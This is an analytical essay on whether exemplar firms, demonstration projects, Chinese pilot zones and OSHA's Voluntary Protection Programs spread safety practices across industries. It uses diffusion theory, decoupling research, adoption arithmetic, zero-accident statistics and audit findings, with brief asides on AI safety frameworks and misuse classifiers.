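# Can exemplar firms and demonstration projects spread safety practices across an industry?

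## How exemplar schemes are meant to work

An exemplar scheme is a programme through which a government or an industry body publicly singles out a firm, site or place as a model for others to copy. The model is the exemplar, and the firms or sites meant to copy it are its followers. The idea has a long history in farming. In the early twentieth century, the American agriculturalist Seaman Knapp argued that working with farmers on their own land could set an example for their neighbours. According to PLAID (2019), a European research project on farm demonstrations, he thought this would bring the findings of experiment stations into general use, which printed bulletins had failed to do.

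Governments now use exemplar schemes for factories, power plants, hospitals and artificial intelligence, often in the hope that safety practices will spread with the technology. For example, a ministry might name a model factory, open it to visitors and publicise its output. Ten years later, most of the factory's rivals may own the same machines, but counting the machines would not show whether those rivals also run the same safety checks.

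Exemplar schemes come in four main kinds. Lighthouse factories are plants that an organisation holds up as leaders in new production technology, as the World Economic Forum does through its Global Lighthouse Network. A pilot zone is a city or district with permission or money to try a technology or policy before the rest of the country. China's government has named a series of cities as pilot zones for AI. A recognition scheme, such as the US workplace safety regulator's Voluntary Protection Programs, awards a badge for good performance, often with benefits such as fewer inspections. *The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy* (1978), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes a demonstration project as one that runs an innovation under realistic conditions, at or near full scale, either to help officials make policy or to promote the innovation's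 use. The federal solar heating demonstrations of the 1970s are an example.

### The chain from exemplar to follower

All four kinds depend on the same sequence. Someone selects an exemplar and shows its results, and followers then notice the results, believe them, learn how to achieve them, adopt the practice and keep using it. If each of these seven steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about one time in five. In practice the steps are not independent, since a firm with good engineers is more likely both to believe a result and to reproduce it. Still, the arithmetic shows how a scheme can do well at most steps and change very little.

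The usual problem with selection is that officials pick firms that were already better or richer than the rest. This positive selection makes the exemplar's results overstate what the scheme achieves. Good project management can encourage it. Baer, Johnson and Merrow (1976), in *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects*, examined 24 US projects for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The successful ones tended to be initiated outside the federal government, to have local partners who shared the cost and risk, and to be in industries that were ready to sell the product. A sensible official would look for those features, but many of the firms meant to follow will lack them. Politics can also affect selection, because a demonstration can be a compromise between people who want a large programme and people who want none. A site chosen for that reason may not be a good model.

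Once there is an exemplar, its sponsors have to decide whether they are testing something or advertising it. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that when nobody states the purpose, an agency may end up promoting an innovation that Congress still regards as unproved. Testing an innovation in public is also a poor way to advertise it. At Freeport, Texas, engineers were still developing a desalination process while the demonstration plant ran. Their work improved its performance but interrupted its operation. Potential buyers wrongly concluded that the process was unreliable, and it did not spread.

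Getting followers to notice a new practice seems easier than getting them to believe in it. Baer and colleagues concluded that spreading information was not a serious problem. The standard account of how people come to accept new things is Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. Rogers treated diffusion as communication among the members of a social system over time, and held that people judge an innovation by how they perceive five attributes. The reference entry *Policy Diffusion* lists these as relative advantage (whether it is better than current practice), compatibility with existing habits and needs, complexity, trialability (whether it can be tried on a small scale first) and observability (whether others can see the results). A faster loom does well on most of these, but a routine for reporting near misses does badly on observability because others cannot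 see the accidents it prevents.

Even when results are visible, people interpret them differently. *Learning from Self and Learning from Others*, by Kondylis, Loeser and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Bangladesh in which the effects of farm demonstrations persisted. However, their model suggests that farmers' beliefs about the returns to the new technology varied widely, and that this made adoption erratic as they learned.

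Several promising projects have failed to pass on their know-how. In one American city, municipal staff designed a mechanism that let smaller crews collect refuse. It worked very well there, but no firm that fits out garbage trucks had taken part in the project, and afterwards no company would market it. In schools, the Office of Technology Assessment observed, an innovation seemed to take hold only where staff adapted it heavily to local needs, which left little for the next school to copy.

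The best evidence on this link comes from a randomised experiment that changed the management practices of Indian weaving firms. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the firms nine years later and found, in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, that few of the practices had spread between firms, but many had spread within firms to plants outside the original treatment. Know-how apparently spreads much more readily between plants with the same owner than between competitors. The experiment was not an exemplar scheme, however, because nobody presented the improved plants as models. It shows how little practices spread between firms without help, but not how much organised visits or training might add.

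Adoption then depends on whether followers have a reason to change. Baer and colleagues found that diffusion follows "market pull" more than "technology push", and that demonstrations are weak tools against institutional barriers. Nuclear power illustrates the point. When the US Atomic Energy Commission ran its first reactor demonstrations in the 1950s, electric utilities could not buy liability insurance against accidents. No further demonstration could have removed that obstacle. Congress removed it by capping the damages that victims could claim, and later demonstrations did promote the technology. (RAND researchers wrote the body of the 1978 assessment from which this case comes, and one of them had also worked on the 1976 study, so the two are better read as one body of evidence than as independent confirmation.)

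Firms also copy practices for reasons that have little to do with whether the practices work. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) described three pressures that make organisations in the same field increasingly alike. Coercive pressure comes from the state or from powerful customers, who can impose sanctions or withhold business. Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty, when managers cannot tell what works and so imitate peers who seem successful. Normative pressure comes from a shared sense of what is proper, which professionals acquire in training and carry from employer to employer. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews later research.

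Exemplar schemes rely mainly on imitation. Researchers have found that firms do imitate, and that they favour peers that are similar to them or prestigious, so a famous exemplar has an advantage. But if managers copy because they are unsure, wide adoption is poor evidence that the practice is good. Imitation is also not obviously the strongest of the three influences. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that regulation probably gives firms a stronger incentive to adopt new technology than ordinary market forces do, because it is coercive.

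Finally, firms have to keep the practices they adopt. Nine years after the experiment, the Indian plants had dropped about half of the practices they took up during it. Manager turnover and directors' lack of time were two of the reasons that firms cited most. Both are common in business, and safety routines seem vulnerable to them too, because they also depend on particular people finding the time.

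### Machines, routines and results

Three things can spread along this chain. Deployment is putting a technology into use. A risk management practice is a routine for finding, measuring and reducing hazards, such as incident reporting, testing before release or independent review. A safety outcome is the harm that results, such as accidents, injuries or infections.

Deployment can rise with no change in practice, because a firm can buy a machine but has to build a routine out of its own staff's time. Deployment also changes safety outcomes by itself, for better or worse. A robot that takes over a press may remove a worker from danger without any new routine. But if the number of machines grows tenfold while the accident rate per machine halves, accidents rise fivefold. Accident totals alone therefore cannot show whether good routines have spread.

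A routine may also exist only on paper. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and programmes because society regards these as proper. The legitimacy this brings helps organisations gain resources and survive, whether or not the work improves. Where the official structure conflicts with the work, organisations keep the structure on paper and carry on working as before, which is called decoupling. Their examples include safety. Firms need safety rules and safety departments to avoid charges of negligence, and No Smoking signs serve this purpose "regardless of their enforcement".

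Firms in an industry can therefore have similar documents but very different practices. Meyer and Rowan added that such firms try to minimise inspection, which would expose the gap, and that outside bodies often go along with this and accept credentials at face value. The same worry applies to a frontier safety framework, the document in which an AI company says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. It is harder to check the testing than to confirm that a company has published a framework.

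Their paper is theoretical, and they took no position on whether decoupling does harm overall; people who believe in the façade may work hard behind it to make things run. Later researchers have documented real cases. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a radical reform at Swedish Rail that management formally carried out but that barely changed daily operations. They also report Westphal and Zajac's finding that firms that were late to adopt long-term pay plans for chief executives were less likely than early adopters to put them into effect. If safety routines follow the same pattern, firms that join a scheme late are less likely than early ones to put its routines into practice. Outside pressure can reduce decoupling. In a survey of 302 senior financial executives, those who felt strong pressure from suppliers, customers or shareholders were less likely to keep their company's ethics code separate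 from its strategic decisions.

A firm can also follow a routine faithfully and get little for it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this gap between means and ends has become more common and more important than the gap between policy and practice. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, expects it wherever outsiders struggle to see what firms do, work out what causes what, and measure the results. His example is voluntary sustainability standards. Some researchers found that these standards improved social and environmental results, while others found a modest effect, no effect or a negative one.

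Wijen also sees a trade-off in which tighter compliance can mean poorer results. To prevent paper compliance, scheme designers write concrete and uniform rules, attach strong incentives and circulate "best practices". But uniform rules suit varied and complicated conditions badly, and they leave firms little room for judgement. He suggests that designers can reduce the trade-off by encouraging firms to adopt the goals as their own and by writing separate standards for particular settings. He does not test this conceptual argument, but it gives a reason to doubt that one exemplar's safety routine will suit every follower.

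### What a comparison group adds

Spillover is a change in follower firms caused by the exemplar. Comparing the exemplar before and after the scheme cannot show spillover because it leaves out the followers. It doesn't reliably show the scheme's effect on the exemplar either, since accidents there may have fallen because equipment improved everywhere, a new law came into force, or officials chose a firm that was already improving. Comparing followers before and after is better, but the new law and improved equipment could have affected them too.

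A comparison group consists of firms that resemble the followers but lie outside the exemplar's reach, and so indicates what would have happened anyway. Suppose that 20 per cent of followers run a certain safety check when the ministry names its model factory, and 50 per cent do so ten years later. In a similar region with no model factory the share goes from 20 to 45 per cent. The estimate of spillover is the first change minus the second:

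(50 − 20) − (45 − 20) = 5 percentage points.

Without the second region for comparison, the ministry would have claimed 30. The calculation assumes that the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the exemplar. Assigning exemplars at random is the surest way to make that assumption plausible, but governments seldom do it because they like to choose. Many schemes have had no serious evaluation. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that this was true of most of the social demonstrations the US government set up in the 1960s, and that they produced little knowledge as a result.

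Nine years after the Indian experiment began, the treated plants had dropped half the practices but still used far more of them than the control plants did, which points to a lasting effect. Without the control plants, the researchers would have seen only the decline. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2018) also report a significant gap in performance.

If control plants copy the exemplar, the gap between them narrows, and the scheme appears to have failed even though its practices spread. To measure this spillover, an evaluator needs one group of plants close enough to learn from the exemplar and another too far away to do so. The evaluator also has to count safety checks in both groups, because counting machines would measure only deployment.

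## Why a demonstration proves productivity more easily than safety

Followers may learn all about an exemplar's safety check and still have no good reason to run it themselves. In its simplest form, a firm's decision is to adopt a practice if

v + d·l + s > c

where v, s and c are in dollars a year, and

- v is the productivity gain;
- d is the cut in the probability of an accident in any one year;
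- l is the part of the loss from an accident that the firm itself would bear;
- s is any reward for adopting the practice, or any penalty that the firm avoids by adopting it;
- c is the cost of the practice.

The sum for society replaces l with L, the full loss, including harm to workers, neighbours and customers. It leaves out s because a reward only moves money from one party to another.

### The firm's sum and society's

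Suppose that a safety routine costs $1 million a year and does nothing for output, so v is zero. It cuts the yearly probability of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which makes d 0.005. If an accident would cost the firm $100 million, the firm expects to save 0.005 × $100 million, or $0.5 million a year. That is half the routine's cost, so the firm declines. If an accident would do $1 billion of damage in all, the same routine is worth $5 million a year to society, five times its cost. A reward of $0.6 million a year for adopting the routine, or a fine of that size for not adopting it, would raise the firm's gain from adoption to $1.1 million, which is more than the routine costs. A tool that costs the same and raises output by $3 million a year will spread with no help.

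A harmful tool can spread for the same reason. If the $3 million tool raised the yearly probability of an accident by 0.3 percentage points, the firm's expected accident losses would rise by $0.3 million, and it would still be $1.7 million better off. Society's expected accident losses would rise by $3 million, leaving it $1 million worse off.

The gap between l and L arises partly because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Law can widen it. By this rule, the cap on nuclear damages that helped reactors to spread also reduced what a utility stood to gain from preventing an accident. (The utility would still lose its reactor, so l did not fall to zero.)

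The rule is approximate. A cautious firm might pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss, and a firm close to bankruptcy might pay less. Firms also have other uses for their money. The US Department of Energy's *The Demonstration Project as a Procedure* (1978), by a task force of industrialists, bankers and officials, cites a survey of 203 firms developing new products or services. More than three-quarters of them used return on investment as a principal measure of new ideas. In the task force's account, a firm ranks its options by return and funds them from the top down to a cut-off. It may therefore fund a new packaging line instead of a routine whose benefits barely exceed its cost, so s may have to be larger than the rule implies.

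A project in St Louis shows how a subsidy can persuade a company to try a method. The Union Electric Company burned city refuse along with coal in a federally supported demonstration. The technical risks were fairly low, but the task force inferred that the return had looked too small compared with the company's other opportunities. Federal cost-sharing changed the company's priorities. Social and political problems ended the St Louis project, but other parts of the country took up the method.

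### What an accident-free record proves

A demonstration can reveal v and c within months. The accounts show the cost unless the subsidy obscures it. The Office of Technology Assessment repeated an MIT policy group's advice that a demonstration's financing should reveal its full costs. The group disliked loan guarantees because they hide the size of the subsidy.

A demonstration can show a productivity gain within a few months. Suppose a factory's weekly output has a standard deviation of 4 per cent of its average, and a new machine raises the average by 5 per cent. If nothing else changes, comparing ten weeks of records from before the machine arrived with ten from afterwards gives roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain.

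The other terms are harder to observe. Lawyers and insurers can estimate l, but a demonstration cannot reveal it unless something goes badly wrong. Governments and customers set s. The remaining term, d, is the purpose of a safety practice, and the usual evidence for it is that the exemplar has had no accidents.

Surgeons have met the same problem. During the boom in keyhole surgery, some claimed series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication absent from a series can still happen. Their formula, taken from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, gives the highest risk that is reasonably consistent with no recorded cases.

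To apply it to factories, count in site-years, so that ten sites watched for three years make 30. If the yearly probability of an accident is p, the chance of n site-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Showing that the yearly rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 accident-free site-years.

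One exemplar plant provides few years of data. After ten years without an accident, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its yearly accident risk is still 26 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact equation because the 3/n shortcut is meant for n above 30.) The ten years are also weak evidence that the safeguard works. A plant with a 1 per cent yearly risk has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without an accident, and a plant with a 0.5 per cent risk has a 95 per cent chance. A visitor who initially thought the two risks equally likely should therefore be only 51 per cent confident that the plant has the lower one.

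Statisticians have criticised careless use of the 3/n rule because it gives a worst case, which is seldom the best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the clean record with whatever else is known about the risk, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism, which can distort comparisons between interventions. Both points are fair, and an engineer who knows the accident statistics for a whole industry should use those statistics. But then nearly all of the evidence comes from the industry and very little from the exemplar.

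Showing that a safeguard reduces accidents takes much more data than putting a ceiling on the risk, because it requires a comparison. Suppose again that the yearly rate is 1 per cent without the safeguard and 0.5 per cent with it, and that evaluators follow two groups for n site-years each. They should expect 0.01n accidents in one group and 0.005n in the other, a difference of 0.005n. Chance alone makes that difference vary, with a standard deviation of about √(0.015n), since the variance of a count of rare events is roughly equal to its average. By convention, evaluators accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect where there is none and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. To meet both standards, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the first and 0.84 for the second):

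0.005n = 2.8 × √(0.015n)

This gives n of about 4,700 site-years in each group, in which the evaluators would expect about 47 accidents without the safeguard and 24 with it. With 100 exemplars and 100 comparison plants, they would need 47 years, and both the plants and the safeguard would have changed by then. Drug trials have the same problem. *Potential sampling error in an RCT*, published by INHN, a network for the history of research on psychiatric drugs, warns that a trial with too few patients can miss a real side effect.

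Common injuries are much easier to study than rare accidents. By the same formula, a plant with 50 injuries a year needs only about one year of records before a change and one year after it to detect a fall by half. A demonstration can therefore produce good evidence about cuts and sprains, but a plant can halve its sprains without reducing the chance of an explosion.

### Why prevention spreads slowly

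Everett Rogers later applied his theory of diffusion to this kind of practice. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, defined such innovations as those that usually require action now to avoid an unwanted condition later, and argued that they spread rather slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. He was writing about preventing addiction, but the idea applies more widely. *The diffusion of innovations perspective*, a book chapter on the same theme, gives the examples of a low-salt diet, a burglar alarm and flood insurance. It also states that prevention campaigns based on diffusion theory have tended to work better than others.

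In the adoption rule, delay makes d·l smaller because firms discount money that they will save years from now. Rare accidents add another difficulty, because most owners of a safeguard will never have the accident it guards against, with or without the safeguard, and so will never learn whether it benefited them.

The 24 projects that Baer and colleagues studied for RAND show which practices spread more easily. Their companion volume of case studies includes a nuclear-powered ship, industrialised housing, a plant that made protein concentrate from fish, and a hydraulic knee for amputees. The study separated application success, meaning that the innovation worked at the demonstration site, from diffusion success, meaning that others adopted it. Diffusion success is partly a matter of judgement, since adopters often change what they copy. By this measure, seven of the 24 projects led to significant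 diffusion.

Those seven had all worked at their own sites first. The projects that spread tended to have local initiative, shared costs and an industry ready to sell the product. They also tended to have solved their main technical problems beforehand, involved manufacturers, buyers and regulators in the planning, and avoided tight deadlines. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that no project with a strict time limit spread, and that the limits mostly came from political needs. In Morgantown, West Virginia, officials wanted a driverless transit system running before the next presidential election. Its cost eventually passed $60 million, and for years it did not work reliably.

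It is hard to say how much the demonstrations themselves contributed to the spread. The Department of Energy task force reexamined 13 of the RAND cases, including all seven that spread, and concluded that the government could take credit for no more than three. Three others, including a nuclear reactor that offered its utility large savings, might have spread anyway.

The RAND features also fit profitable innovations better than safety practices. A partner who pays part of the cost usually expects a return, and Baer and colleagues suggested treating willingness to pay as a market test. The safety routine in the worked example would fail that test, even though society would gain five times what it cost. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that when a problem exists because local officials are indifferent to it, requiring them to share the cost may simply give them an excuse to do nothing.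 None of the cases in the RAND study's companion volume is mainly a safety routine, so the study offers no direct evidence on how such routines spread.

Some of its cases are similar, though. Doctors in Alabama tried sending their claims for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to a central computer by telephone line. The system worked and saved the doctors money, but it did not spread, apparently because the savings were too small to overcome the objections of the insurers who paid the claims. The task force was unsure why the insurers objected, but they were not the ones who stood to gain most. The Office of Technology Assessment described a similar mismatch between who decides and who benefits in several firms' trials of day care for their employees' children. The firms judged the trials by absenteeism and staff turnover and did not count the children's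 education as a goal. Most gave up the idea when the results disappointed them, which made sense for the firms but left out the benefit to the children.

Profit is not essential, however. The hydraulic knee and computer analysis of electrocardiograms saved their users no money, but both spread because people could easily see their value in a demonstration. A plant manager cannot judge a lower risk of explosion as directly as an amputee can judge a better knee by walking on it.

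The task force held that, under the energy agency's mandate, government support for a demonstration made sense only if a temporary intervention could correct whatever was holding the market back. Otherwise the government would have to regulate, subsidise or give up its aim. A demonstration can correct ignorance about what a safeguard costs, but the gap between l and L would remain, because visiting a model factory doesn't change a firm's l.

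### What a demonstration can still show

Defenders of exemplar schemes can reply that followers are often less sure of a safeguard's cost than of its value. In the worked example, if the $0.6 million reward is in place but firms believe that the routine costs $1.5 million a year, they will refuse it. If a demonstration then proves that it costs $1 million, they will adopt it. Without the reward, they would still refuse it after the demonstration, because the routine would cost twice what it saves them.

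According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a promotional demonstration should tell potential users what an innovation costs to adopt and use, how reliable it is, how much demand there is for it, and whether they could run it at their own sites. A model factory can show most of this for a safety routine in a year or two of ordinary operation, including how many inspectors the routine needs, how often it stops the line, and whether workers find ways around it. AI companies can offer the same kind of proof by running classifiers, which are filters that screen for misuse, on a working product at a bearable cost.

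A demonstration that a safeguard works may be more useful to regulators than to rival firms. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that officials were increasingly basing rules on technical criteria, in areas such as fabric flammability, aircraft noise and the cleaning of power-plant smoke, and that statutes sometimes required the "best available technology". One federal demonstration, the Refan programme, tested quieter jet engines to inform the aviation regulator's decisions. Firms that oppose a rule often say that nobody can comply with it at a reasonable price, and one plant that does so refutes this. If the regulator then requires the safeguard, the penalty for going without it gives firms a reason to adopt it that the demonstration alone may not.

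Other firms can learn from a demonstration only if they have access to its results. *Across the “Second Valley of Death”* (2017), a report on energy demonstrations published by the Washington think tank ITIF, recommended that publicly funded projects give higher priority to sharing information with all potential users and that officials judge projects partly on how well they do so. The report acknowledges that this may make private partners less willing to invest. That concern seems weaker for a safeguard that doesn't raise productivity, since a firm gives up little competitive advantage by explaining it.

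Evaluators can also learn something about d by counting the events that lead up to accidents. These are often common even though accidents are rare. Airlines, for example, collect reports of near misses. If a plant has 20 near misses a year and a safeguard halves them, the formula that gave 4,700 site-years gives fewer than three in each group.

Tests of safety equipment can also show that a plant has become safer. Suppose that a dangerous build-up of pressure occurs once in ten years at an average plant, and that the shutdown valve fails one time in ten when it is needed. The yearly probability of an accident is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. A valve that fails one time in twenty reduces it to 0.5 per cent. Comparing the two valves by counting explosions would take thousands of years of operation, but engineers could tell them apart with about 430 tests of each, perhaps in a few months.

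This shortcut relies on two assumptions. The first is that the precursor leads to the accident in the same way before and after the change, so that halving one halves the other. This may not hold, since a valve that passes every scheduled test may still jam in a fire. The second is that precursors are counted accurately, which is a particular problem for near misses because people have to report them. Suppose a new reporting routine cuts true near misses from 20 a year to 12 and raises the share that workers report from a quarter to three-quarters. Reports then rise from five to nine. The exemplar's figures look worse even though it has become safer, so a sponsor who wants to show success has a reason to prefer a plant where nobody reports anything. Test failures are less open to this distortion because the tester counts them.

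Proving that a safeguard is affordable and workable is enough when people already have good reason to believe it prevents harm and someone will make firms bear the cost of going without it. For example, a guard on a press physically keeps hands out, so no one needs 4,700 site-years of data to accept that it works, and an inspector can see whether it is there. Such proof is also enough when the firm itself bears much of the loss from that harm and its only doubt was about cost.

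A successful demonstration is not enough when people disagree about whether the safeguard works at all. A management routine for preventing a rare disaster may run smoothly at the exemplar firm, cost little and satisfy inspectors without reducing the risk. Counting precursors can help settle the question if past accidents have shown which ones matter. For a kind of accident that has never happened, engineers have to work out the likely warning signs from theory, and a clean record on the wrong signs would look as reassuring as one on the right signs.

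## How exemplars are chosen, and whether the badge means a site is safe

Followers can learn only from the exemplars chosen for them. The best evidence on how officials choose comes from China, where the central government has for decades tested policies in a few places before extending them nationwide. It is also the best evidence on how far picking places that were already better than average misleads everyone else.

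### Where China tests its policies

A ministry publishes guidelines for a trial, then either assigns places to take part or invites volunteers. If the trial seems to succeed, the government names some of those places as demonstration zones and promotes their experience to everyone else. Its AI pilot zones belong to the same tradition. Officials therefore choose both who tries the policy and whose results to advertise.

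Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, analysed these trials from 1980 onwards. The working paper, Wang and Yang (2021), has the fullest figures. They collected 19,812 government documents and traced 633 experiments by 98 ministries and commissions, including the roughly 46 per cent that never became national policy. For each experiment, they compared income per head, in the year before the trial began, between places that took part and places that did not. Where a province had picked the counties or cities, they compared them only with others in the same province.

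In 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the chosen places were richer on average than the others, and in 50.5 per cent the gap was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level. Random selection would have produced about 50 and 10 per cent. For example, when the Chinese government tested carbon trading in 2011, it chose five cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and two provinces, all of them highly developed. It extended the policy nationwide ten years later, after that single wave of testing.

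Two possible justifications for starting in rich places don't fit the data well. One is that a complicated policy may need capable administrators, but the bias towards rich places was slightly weaker for complex experiments that involved several ministries. The other is that a government that has already made up its mind may want a showcase more than a test, but the bias was clearly stronger for policies whose future was uncertain, where a fair test matters most. China's own planning commission says that test sites "should be fairly representative".

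Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the bias to officials' careers and connections. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3 per cent more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one saw no such gain. Cities took on more experiments when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned 28.8 per cent more experiments there.

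Local officials also put unusual effort into the trials. Wang and Yang matched each experiment to one of six categories of county spending, such as infrastructure or farming. During the experiment, spending in that category rose by about 5 per cent compared with the county's other categories and with the same category in other counties. Counties that adopted a policy only when it went national showed no such increase.

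The central government did not fully correct for any of this. Wang and Yang tested this by looking for events that would improve a test site's results without making the policy any better. One was a windfall from selling land for development. They predicted these windfalls from national interest rates and the slope of a county's land, so that the experiment itself could not have caused them. If a test county's land revenue doubled in a year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. A change of local leader that raised career incentives by one standard deviation made it 7.1 points more likely.

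This made national policy worse. Among places outside the trials, those that resembled the test sites gained more growth from the policy than the others, so the system favoured richer regions. On average, the effect on growth was 74 per cent smaller outside the test sites.

One reform let provinces deal directly with counties, which gave the counties more control over their budgets. The early rounds went to richer counties, which benefited, but poorer counties lost ground. Wang and Yang estimate that extending the reform nationwide would have had a net effect of about zero. The government never did so, perhaps because the trial ran for over a decade and eventually reached ordinary counties.

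These results are about growth, and they do not show whether launching policies untested would have been worse. Positive selection is not inevitable. Wang and Yang cite research that found little of it among the US states that lead on new policies. Still, safety routines seem at least as vulnerable to this problem as economic reforms, because they depend on skilled staff and on officials paying attention after a trial ends. Followers can sometimes make up for the difference by adapting what they copy. But in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) conclude that tighter central control since 2013 has led Chinese local governments to adapt policies less, often at an economic cost.

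### How an American workplace earns its flag

A recognition scheme is designed to give its badge to sites that are already good. Its value depends on whether it identifies those sites correctly and whether it makes them or anyone else safer.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set up the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982 to recognise workplaces with exemplary safety management. Under the current rules, in OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), a site that wants the main award, called Star, must have run a full safety management system for at least a year. The system has seven elements, including worker participation, hazard assessment and training. The site must have no open OSHA investigation and no wilful violation in the past five years. If its workers have a union, the union must support the application or at least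 not oppose it.

OSHA also looks at a site's rates over three years for all recordable injuries and illnesses, and for those serious enough to cause time off, restricted duties or a transfer. Both rates must be below the industry average for at least one of the three latest years. OSHA gives a lower award, Merit, to sites with good systems and a realistic plan to reduce their rates within two years.

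An evaluation team then visits the site on a date OSHA arranges with the company. The first visit usually takes three to five OSHA staff about four days, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The team tours the site, interviews workers and managers, and checks the injury records. Some members may be employees of other VPP companies whom OSHA has trained as volunteers. OSHA has called these volunteers "the backbone of VPP". The site has up to 90 days to correct any hazards the team finds, and the head of OSHA makes the final decision.

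Approved sites receive a flag and a plaque, and OSHA removes them from its list for programmed inspections, which it plans in advance rather than in response to an accident or complaint. It still inspects them after a death, a serious incident or a worker's complaint. In the adoption rule, this relief is part of s, the reward for adopting a practice. The relief is small for a typical workplace. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* reports 17,170 programmed inspections in fiscal year 2024. GAO counted about 8.6 million private worksites nationwide, and federal OSHA covers roughly half the states. If it is responsible for half the worksites, about one in 250 can expect a programmed inspection in a given year. OSHA concentrates on dangerous industries, however, so a refinery gains much more from the exemption than an office does, and the sites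 that gain the most are also those where a mistaken badge could do the most harm.

Inspection relief for VPP sites probably does not free inspectors to visit worse employers, which is the usual argument for it. A first evaluation takes 12 to 20 staff-days, far more than the occasional inspection it replaces would take at most sites. Safety+Health's *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP* reported that OSHA has admitted the programme has stretched its resources and made it harder to check the quality of applicants. A better argument is that VPP sites see more of the regulator than they otherwise would. They get a thorough visit every few years, although they know the date and the visit seldom leads to a penalty. OSHA cannot use what the visiting team learns for enforcement unless the site refuses to correct a hazard.

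Star sites send OSHA a self-evaluation every February, and a team normally returns every three to five years. A site whose three-year injury rates rise above the industry average goes on a two-year plan to reduce them. After a work-related death, OSHA suspends the site's status while it inspects. If OSHA then issues citations, the regional head meets the company and decides whether to remove the site. A site that OSHA expels after a death must wait three years to reapply, but one that withdraws to avoid expulsion can reapply a year after the case closes.

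### What auditors found behind the flag

The rules were looser when GAO examined the programme, which had grown from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. OSHA's national office had been giving each region an annual target for new sites, so OSHA staff had a reason to approve applicants, just as Chinese ministers had a reason to favour places they knew.

GAO looked at the 30 sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of them stay in the program until their next scheduled review. One of the 17 had three separate fatal accidents. Another site kept its Star status after inspectors found ten violations related to a death, including seven serious ones and one for discrepancies in its injury logs. Of the other 13 sites, five withdrew, five went on probation and three were still under investigation.

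The injury figures were also unreliable. OSHA's main evidence for the programme was that its members reported rates about 50 per cent below their industries' averages. At 35 per cent of the sampled sites with the necessary data, the reported rates differed from those OSHA's own teams noted for the same period. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. In almost 80 per cent of cases, the regions had not obtained the approval they needed to see workers' medical records, so they could not properly check the numbers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's injury limits to pressure workers not to report injuries. Others said the programme had improved relations with managers, and at one site it had led to the repair of hazards workers had complained about for years.

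No one had established whether VPP reduced injuries. OSHA had not compared VPP sites with similar sites outside the programme. It had commissioned a study from the polling firm Gallup, which sent a questionnaire to every site in the federal programme, but only 46 per cent responded, 34 per cent completed it, and nobody verified their answers. The study also did not account for other influences on injury rates. It asked about the outreach and mentoring through which VPP sites are meant to help other employers, but with so few responses it could not show whether those employers had changed anything.

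Four years later, a second audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), found that 236 of 1,834 participants (13 per cent) either had injury rates above their industry's average (157 sites) or had been cited for serious, wilful or repeated violations (79 sites). Most stayed in the programme, and 55 of the 79 cited sites kept the same status. The rules let a site with high rates stay for up to six years, because OSHA took three or four years to establish that the rates were high and then allowed two more to bring them down.

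The auditors also compared the injury rates in the national records for 63 sites with OSHA's visit reports. For 38 sites, the recorded rate was off by half or more. About 11 per cent of participants appeared overdue for re-evaluation, though OSHA later supplied records that accounted for some of them. The inspector general criticised OSHA for not asking, after a serious violation, whether its evaluators should have spotted the problem. This may be the most useful criticism, because a scheme can improve its evaluations only by studying the sites it misjudged.

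OSHA accepted the recommendations but objected to the claim that 13 per cent of sites were failing to protect their workers fully. It argued that injury rates are only one of many measures and reflect past performance. They also fluctuate, particularly at small sites, so OSHA averages them over three years. It said it had handled the great majority of cases according to its rules, and that a May 2013 policy would make its response to violations more consistent.

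The statistical part of this defence is sound. If an industry averages 2.4 recordable cases a year per 100 workers, a 100-worker plant that is twice as safe should expect 1.2. Chance will still put it above the industry average in about 12 per cent of years, but over three years combined that probability falls to about 3 per cent. Expelling sites after one bad year would therefore remove many good ones.

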